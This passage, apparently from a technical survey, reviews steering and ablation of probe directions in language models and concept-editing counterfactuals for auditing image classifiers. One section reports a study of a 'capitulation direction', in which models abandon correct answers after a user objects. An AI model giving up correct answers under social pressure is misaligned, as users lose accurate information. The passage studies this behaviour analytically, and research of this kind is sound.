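The random step is perpendicular to the probe's weights, so it leaves the probe's score unchanged, yet it removed about a quarter as much social content as steering away from "social" did. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the whole decrease to the concept. Relative to the random direction, steering toward "social" at step size 16 had a larger effect (+23.7 points) than steering away from it (−17.8 points). This correction is rough because it uses a single random direction, and another might have raised the share of social content.

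The same method failed in Gemma-4-31B, even though social events were about as easy to predict in that model. At step size 8, steering in either direction lowered the share of social events, and most of the stories degenerated. At 16 and above, none of the steered stories contained any recognisable events. A test of only the negative direction might have been reported as a successful edit, because the share of social events fell as intended.

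In OLMo, too, steering towards one concept affected others. At step size 32, pushing towards "social" reduced the share of events that changed a character's thoughts or feelings by 16 points and the share that changed the physical world by 24 points. An event could have several labels, so an increase in social events did not require a decrease in the others.

Jung and colleagues gave the random step the same length as the probe step, which leaves open whether it disturbed the model equally. Raj matched random directions by their effect on unrelated prompts, much as Sadeghi and Becker did. The mean-difference steps shifted the probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the matched random steps averaged close to zero. An average near zero can hide sizeable effects of individual random directions, because positive and negative effects cancel. In Sadeghi and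 Becker's test with "unknown", for example, a random direction raised refusals on the rarely repeated wrong answers by 9 points in Qwen, compared with 30 for the mean difference at the same side effect.

### Detectable directions that do nothing when removed

Another test removes a direction n from the hidden state h instead of adding it. If n has length 1, replacing h with h − (h·n)n sets the component of h along n to zero. If the model relies on that component, its behaviour should change.

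Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for the direction in which hidden states differ when a model is about to abandon a correct answer because the user objects. They computed mean differences between cases where the model gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question, and then removed the direction at every layer:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in abandoned answers | 95% interval |
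|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | −2.1 points | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | +1.4 points | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | −4.8 points | −8.3 to −1.2 |

All three directions predicted the outcome better than directions fitted to shuffled labels, but only the one in Qwen2.5-7B had a measurable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's accuracy predicts whether the model uses it. Three models are too few to establish this, and the interval for the smallest model includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes an effect that large.

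These directions were mean differences, so the covariance adjustment cannot explain the failures. The direction may reflect something that accompanies giving in, such as the wording of the objection, which differed between the compared cases. Or the model may also encode the same information in other directions, so removing one has little effect.

Two other studies from autumn 2026 found the same gap. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing probe directions from a network that solves Sudokus and mazes had a small effect, similar to that of removing random directions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split hidden states into many features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the output far more often than removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

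Adding a detectable direction can also fail to steer a model. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small model to combine six numbers into a target number, writing out its search as it went. By the end of the search, a probe could predict whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. But adding probe weights, mean differences or vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely did not consistently improve the model's reasoning. Perhaps no single vector could, because every puzzle needs a different calculation.

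### What carries over to images

The formula for w_λ also applies to latent codes, but λ hardly matters for PGGAN's random codes, which vary equally in all directions. The codes that an encoder computes from photographs or X-rays can vary much more in some directions than in others, so the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for editing it, as it did in the language models. The result with matched texts also suggests estimating a direction from the kind of images one wants to edit, since a direction learned from celebrity portraits may work less well on passport photographs.

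A linear classifier can find a direction that predicts a concept but has no effect on the model's output when edited. Such directions should be rarer in an autoencoder than in a language model, because the encoder is trained to store what the decoder uses. A language model's hidden state has no such decoder, and later layers can get the same information from other tokens.

Step sizes for language models do not transfer to image generators. Sadeghi and Becker's limit allowed only slight changes in the model's predictions, while a counterfactual image has to change visibly. At the other extreme, OLMo still wrote mostly coherent stories after steps of 16 standard deviations, whereas PGGAN's faces lose their identity beyond about 5.

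Images also have no obvious equivalent of neutral text. One could limit the identity loss measured by a face-recognition network and compare how much each direction changes the intended attribute. *StyleSpace Analysis* instead matched the intended change and compared the other changes. Either way, the measure has to cover the side effects that matter. For example, a limit on identity loss would allow almost any change to hair, because face-recognition networks are largely insensitive to it.

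Random directions are easy to test on images. In a 512-dimensional space, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with any given concept direction. If equally disruptive steps along several random directions also make faces score as older, image damage is probably raising the age score.

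## Explaining a separate classifier with concept edits

Editing a latent code along a probe's weights always changes the probe's score, but the probe is trained without the separate target classifier. Suppose a network f decides whether a face is smiling, and we want to know whether make-up affects its decisions. A make-up probe provides an editing direction d, but d contains no information about f. To see how f responds to the edit, one has to decode the edited code and run f on the resulting image.

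For a small step s along the probe's direction d, f's score changes by about s(g·d), where g is the gradient of f's score for the decoded image with respect to the code. This gradient depends on f and the decoder but not on the probe, so even an accurate probe can give a direction perpendicular to g, and the edit then barely changes f's score. If the score does change, the cause may be something in the image other than the concept. When Shen and colleagues added glasses to PGGAN's faces, for example, the gender score rose more than the eyeglasses score. A classifier that relied on signs of gender but not on glasses would react to that edit.

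### Running the audit

An auditor edits one concept in the latent codes of many images, decodes the results, and runs the target classifier f on the edited and unedited versions. The two main measures are the average change in f's score and the share of images for which f's decision flips.

The two measures can differ a lot. If an edit raises every score by 0.05 and the threshold is 0.5, it flips only the images that started between 0.45 and 0.5. Flips in opposite directions need separate counts. If 6% of faces flip to "smiling" and 5% flip to "not smiling", the net change is one percentage point, even though 11% of the decisions changed.

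The step size should depend on how much the concept changes in the picture, not on whether f's decision flips. Nearly any direction will eventually flip the decision if the auditor keeps lengthening the step. Methods for finding counterfactual explanations instead start with a target decision and search for a change that produces it, so they need some other limit on the size of the change.

### Controls

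The edited image should be compared with the unedited reconstruction, not the original photograph. Suppose f's score drops by 0.12 from the photograph to the reconstruction, and by 0.30 from the photograph to the edited image. The edit accounts for only the remaining 0.18.

The reconstruction must also go through the same procedure as the edit. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) ran edits that requested no change. The average pixel error was 0.007 with ordinary decoding but 0.130 with guidance, which amplifies the requested change during decoding. An auditor who used guidance for the edits but not the reconstructions would attribute the extra error to the concept.

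A second control checks that the concept changed. Without it, a lack of response from f could mean either that f ignores the concept or that the edit failed. The probe cannot provide this check because the edit raises its latent-space score by construction. Jain, Sangroya and Vig (2025), in *DifCluE*, edited faces towards blond hair or bangs and scored the results with a separate network trained on CelebA's 40 attributes. Such networks also make mistakes, and theirs had 81% recall and 80% precision for blond hair. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, human annotators label the generated faces instead.

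The third control checks whether anything else changed. If the auditor can measure the side effects, simple algebra can sometimes correct for them. Suppose one edit raises a make-up score by 0.6 and a hair-length score by 0.3, and f's score rises by 0.06. A second edit raises make-up by 0.1 and hair length by 0.5, and f's score rises by 0.10. If the effects add up, and a and b are f's responses to one unit of make-up and of hair length, then

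0.6a + 0.3b = 0.06

0.1a + 0.5b = 0.10

The solution is a = 0 and b = 0.2, so f does not depend on make-up, even though the make-up edit raised its score. The correction fails if f responds to something nobody measured, such as the lighting. Steps along random directions, as in the language-model experiments, help detect whether f responds to general image damage.

### A smile classifier

In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues audited a network that detects smiles in CelebA photographs with 89% accuracy. They trained a GAN with 128-dimensional latent codes, then an encoder to estimate an image's code. For each attribute, they encoded 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it, trained a linear classifier on 80% of the codes, and scaled its weight vector to unit length.

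They edited randomly generated faces rather than photographs. This satisfies the first control, because the unedited image comes from the same generator and has no reconstruction error. The steps ranged from −1 to 1. If the codes have the usual variance of 1, a full step moves a face one standard deviation along the direction, well within the range of ordinary faces.

The smile classifier's errors on real photographs already suggested a bias:

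| Faces | Unsmiling faces classified as smiling | Smiling faces classified as unsmiling |
|---|---|---|
| With heavy make-up | 19.0% | 4.1% |
| Without heavy make-up | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Not labelled male | 16.5% | 5.0% |
| Labelled male | 11.9% | 11.2% |

Both kinds of error suggest that the classifier is biased towards predicting "smiling" for faces with heavy make-up. But it shows the same pattern for faces not labelled male, and the two groups overlap substantially. The error rates therefore can't show whether the classifier responds to make-up or to other features that differ between men and women, but an edit that changed only make-up could.

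When Denton and colleagues edited youth, blond hair, stubble or make-up, some of the classifier's decisions flipped, although the mouths looked nearly the same. The average score changed roughly in proportion to the step size. Scores changed more for faces that started between 0.3 and 0.7.

Some of that difference is expected if the score is a logistic probability. Adding 0.4 to the logit raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.60, but raises one of 0.99 only to 0.993. The average change in probability therefore depends on how many faces start near the threshold. Also reporting changes in the logit would make classifiers that differ in confidence easier to compare.

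To check that the classifier's decisions were not erratic, they took pairs of generated faces classified as smiling and decoded random points on the line between their codes. The classifier labelled 98% of the new faces as smiling, and the same share as unsmiling when both original faces were unsmiling. But this does not show how often an irrelevant edit flips a decision. If the score were a linear function of the code, every point between two "smiling" codes would also count as smiling, however sensitive the classifier was to make-up. Measuring how often random steps of the same length as the edits flip the decision would provide a baseline.

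The remaining controls were informal. Denton and colleagues inspected the images themselves and left a larger study with human raters to future work. They had balanced the training examples by gender and smiling, but the make-up direction still sometimes changed hair length or added or removed a beard. The audit therefore shows that the classifier responds to these edits, but not that it responds to make-up.

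They chose not to edit gender because such an edit would change several features that people associate with men or women. They recommend editing only observable features, which also makes the result easier to interpret. If a "gender" edit flipped a decision, any of those features could have caused it.

### Reversing the score of an approximate classifier

Bender and Morik train a probe to reproduce the outputs of the target classifier f instead of human labels, so the probe's weights w approximate what f responds to. Their method also needs a set of directions v for separate concepts, which come either from labelled images or from the main directions in which the codes vary.

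As described earlier, the method reverses the probe's score by adding −2(w·z)/(w·v) times v to the code. If v has length 1, the code moves a distance of 2D/|cos θ|, where D is its distance from the probe's boundary and θ is the angle between v and w:

| cos θ | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2D |
| 0.5 | 4D |
| 0.1 | 20D |
| 0.04 | 50D |

The first row is an ordinary reflection, and the last is typical of two unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space. The formula reverses the probe's score along every direction that is not exactly perpendicular to w, so a reversal doesn't show whether the concept matters to f. The step length is more informative. A concept that has to change 25 times as much as in a reflection is probably irrelevant to f, and the decoded image is unlikely to be realistic.

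Small errors in w matter most for these nearly perpendicular directions. If w·v should be 0.05 but the fitted probe gives 0.01, the code moves five times too far. If the fitted value is −0.01, the code moves in the wrong direction.

A probe can also match f's outputs while relying on different features. Bender and Morik's main test used a classifier for blond hair, trained on images in which gender agreed with hair colour 98% of the time. A probe that used only hair colour and one that used only gender would agree on 98% of such images. If the probe is fitted to images with the same correlation, only the remaining 2% can show which feature f uses. The probe also misses any response of f that is not linear in the code.

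The experiments tested ResNet-18 and a linear classifier that works directly on the codes of the image model CLIP. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that flipped the decision of the classifier f. A flip counted only if a second network, trained from scratch to imitate f, also changed its decision.

| Method | ResNet-18 | Linear classifier | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 20.0 | 10.5 | 0.01 |
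| ACE | 26.5 | 11.5 | 0.01 |
| FastDiME | 12.0 | 11.5 | 1.25 |
| SCE | 92.0 | – | 0.02 |
| Bender and Morik | 42.0 | 49.0 | 12.04 |

The other four methods use the target classifier's gradients. SCE cannot be used with the linear classifier.

The second network helps exclude adversarial changes, since noise that exploits the exact weights of f is unlikely to work on a network with different weights. But it does not check whether the edit changed the intended concept. If f relies on gender, a good imitation of f does too, and both predictions can flip without any change in hair colour.

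Many edits fail even when w is exact. The linear classifier is a linear function of the code, so every edit reverses its score in the latent space, but only 49% of the images counted as flips. The rest failed either because the decoded image did not match the edited code closely enough or because the second network disagreed. With ResNet-18, where w is only approximate, the rate was 42%, so the approximation may have lowered the rate comparatively little.

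Bender and Morik describe SCE as slightly better than their method, but SCE's flip rate on ResNet-18 is more than twice as high. The two methods are much closer in how well they help to repair the classifier. In the repair, a "teacher" selects counterfactuals that flip the decision without changing the hair colour, and the classifier trains on them with their original labels. Using SCE's images closed 23.4% of the gap to perfect accuracy, compared with 20.4% for Bender and Morik's. (The accuracies they report elsewhere, 74.3% before and 78.3% after, imply about 16% for their method.) Their method is about 600 times as fast, so it may be the better choice for producing training images in bulk, but it fails to flip the decision more than half the time, which is a serious drawback when explaining a particular decision to someone.

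### Learning a direction from the classifier's responses

Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, also start from the target classifier but use its responses to decoded images. They take a single image's code in a diffusion autoencoder, add many small random changes, decode the results, and record f's score for each picture and how different it looks from the original. They then train a small network to predict both values from the code.

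The editing direction is the gradient, at the original code, of this small network's output, which is a weighted sum of the two predictions. The difference between a picture and itself is already at its minimum, so the difference term should have almost no slope there and the direction should mostly follow f's score. Unlike Latent Shift, the method needs only f's outputs, not its internals, and reuses one direction for the whole data set.

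For each new image, the method decodes images at a range of steps along the direction, runs f on each one, and keeps the step that best balances changing the score against staying similar to the original. Running f on the decoded images removes the need for a formula to predict when its decision will flip. A single direction flipped 96.0% of age decisions and 97.5% of smile decisions on CelebA-HQ. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, the flip rate ranged from 74.7% for lung lesions to 91.4% for lung opacity.

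These directions are not labelled with the concepts they change. The age direction changed the skin and mouth of one woman but mainly the upper lip of two men. Sobieski and Biecek suggest that the classifier associates moustaches with age. An auditor could test this by training a moustache probe, using its direction to add moustaches, and measuring how f's output changes.

More than one direction can flip the classifier's decision. Repeating the procedure with five different starting images kept the flip rate close to 96%, but the resulting directions changed the eyes, chin and skin in different ways. A high flip rate therefore does not single out one direction as the explanation of the classifier. Many directions have some component along f's gradient, and when that component is small, the search over step sizes compensates with a larger step.

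To find which changed pixels affected f's score, Sobieski and Biecek decode a series of images between the original and the counterfactual. For each pixel, they divide the change in f's score from one image to the next by the change in the pixel, average these ratios, and multiply the average by the pixel's total change. In their example, the resulting map highlights the teeth and the tip of the nose.

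The map is difficult to interpret because f's score responds to all the pixels changing together. If a pixel changes by the same amount at every step, its own change cancels out of the calculation, and its value on the map equals the total change in f's score, whether or not f uses that pixel. Other pixels' values differ from this total according to how unevenly those pixels change along the path. A more direct test would be to restore the original pixels in one area and run f again.

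Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *LeapFactual* that the smallest edit that flips f usually stops just past the classifier's learned boundary, which may not be where the classes really differ. The classifier may label an edited digit a 6 even though it doesn't look like one. They treat this as a failure and design their method to move further into the new class. But for someone who wants to know where the classifier goes wrong, such an image is the right evidence.

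### Clustering the differences

*Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering* (Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) introduces CDLC, a method that looks for several directions per class. The paper uses it to explain a network that classifies skin lesions into eight types. For every training image, a diffusion model guided by the classifier generates a counterfactual for each of the other types. CDLC encodes both images, subtracts the original's code from the counterfactual's, and scales the difference to length 1. It then clusters the differences and uses the average of each cluster as an editing direction.

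This resembles the method of paired images, except that the classifier determines what differs within each pair. The directions need no concept labels and can include features that nobody thought to label. People still have to interpret the directions. For example, Varshney and colleagues describe one as "reddish core with blue-gray dots" and compare it with features in the medical literature.

The reported success rates for six directions on new images are 70% to 85%. An edit counted as a success if it raised the probability of the intended class by any amount compared with the unedited reconstruction, so an edit with no systematic effect would succeed about half the time. For squamous cell carcinoma, choosing the best of five directions for each image raised the probability by only about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 41 points for benign keratosis with seven directions.

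The success rate also depends heavily on the step size. For the carcinoma direction, it rose from 52% to 70% as the step grew from 60 to 80, the largest tested. For the melanoma direction, it was highest at the smallest step tested, falling from 71% at 40 to 63% at 60. The classifier thus labelled fewer images as melanoma after the larger edit, perhaps because the images became less realistic.

Many of the edits turned lesions pink or violet regardless of the target class. Varshney and colleagues suggest the colour could come from the diffusion model, from correlations the classifier has learned, or from real signs of disease. The separate names for their clusters may also overstate how distinct the clusters are. The eight melanoma directions have an average cosine of 0.68 with each other, so each has a cosine of about 0.85 with their average. A shared colour shift could account for some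 of this overlap. Rerunning the classifier on greyscale versions of the images would help test whether the colour matters.

Generating the counterfactuals for melanoma alone took nearly 43 hours on a GPU. CDLC's reported fivefold speed-up over an earlier method applies only to finding the directions after that step, which took 15 minutes instead of 80. Overall, the two methods took about the same time. A probe needs only one pass of the encoder over a set of labelled images, but it can only be trained for a concept someone has already thought of.

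### Putting concepts inside the generator

C-VCE, by Oueslati and colleagues, builds concepts into the image generator, a diffusion model. A layer added at the narrowest point of the model's network predicts labelled concepts such as "smiling". A user can replace one of these predictions, and the rest of the network generates the image from the new value.

C-VCE also limits where the image can change. A classifier's gradient marks the areas most relevant to the concept. Inside them, the network removes noise according to the new concept value. Elsewhere, the method replaces the network's noise prediction with

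(x_t − √α_t · x̂)/√(1 − α_t)

where x_t is the current noisy image, x̂ is the original and α_t is the share of the original's variance that remains. This is exactly the noise that separates x_t from the original, so removing it restores the original in those areas. An edit along a probe's weights has no such protection and can change any part of the picture.

When adding smiles, C-VCE flipped 97.9% of an external classifier's decisions, compared with 99.8% for a method guided by a classifier's gradients, but C-VCE changed pixels 31% less on average. It is less flexible than probing, because adding a concept requires retraining the generator with new labels, whereas a probe can be added to an existing autoencoder. The layer represents the generator's own concepts, so explaining a separate classifier still requires running that classifier on the images.

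The methods differed most when Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The gradient-guided method flipped the beard classifier in 75% of cases, often by adding unconvincing facial hair. C-VCE flipped it in 1% and otherwise left the faces without beards. The researchers see this as an advantage because the generator follows the correlations in its training data.

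This can be a disadvantage in an audit. Auditors often use generated images to test rare combinations, for which there are too few real photographs. If C-VCE does not add the beard, the target classifier's score will hardly change, and an auditor who skips the concept check may conclude that beards on women do not affect the classifier.

### Which other features should change?

Checking an edit for side effects requires deciding which changes are errors. In photographs, smiling may be correlated with an open mouth, lipstick and a full head of hair. Smiling can open the mouth, but it does not affect how much hair a person has. Correlations alone do not determine which of these features should change with the smile, as with Pan and Bareinboim's ageing faces.

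Rasal and colleagues found that smile edits sometimes removed a person's hair or glasses. They addressed this with a causal graph they specified themselves. In the graph, smiling affects whether the mouth is open, and smiling, an open mouth and eyeglasses affect the image. Gender, lipstick, baldness and hats also affect the image but stay fixed during every edit.

The method makes a counterfactual in three steps. First, in a step called abduction, it infers from the photograph what the labels leave out and stores this in a semantic code and a noise pattern. It then changes the chosen label and any labels that depend on it in the graph. Finally, it decodes the image from the new labels and the stored information. Adding the semantic code roughly halved the change in appearance that a smile edit caused (an LPIPS of 0.066 instead of 0.139), but the edits succeeded slightly less often, with a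 separate classifier's F1 score for the intended expression falling from 99 to 95.

The graph prevents some errors but introduces its own assumptions. The method opens the mouth whenever it adds a smile, although by White's counts a quarter of the smiling faces in CelebA have closed mouths. A target classifier that responds to the edit could be responding to the smile or to the visible teeth. An auditor should keep the mouth closed to test whether the classifier relies on teeth, but should open it to test how the classifier would treat the same person smiling, if that person's mouth would open.

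A ranking of the causes of a classifier's decisions also depends on the assumed causal graph. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) used causal counterfactuals to examine a network that rates the attractiveness of faces. Pale skin had the largest positive influence on the rating and baldness the largest negative one. Simpler image transformations had failed to reveal the skin colour bias. But if the graph made baldness depend on age, some of the effect of baldness would also count towards age, and the ranking could change even if the classifier stayed the same.

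The choice of graph is easier when a feature has no effect on the rest of the image. Some mammograms show small triangular or circular markers placed on the skin, and classifiers have learned to associate them with breast cancer. Removing a marker should leave the tissue unchanged. Rasal and colleagues removed 95% of the triangles and 92% of the circles while holding the labels for breast density and cancer fixed. If the tissue in the decoded images is unchanged, the change in a cancer classifier's score after removal measures how much the classifier relies on the marker.
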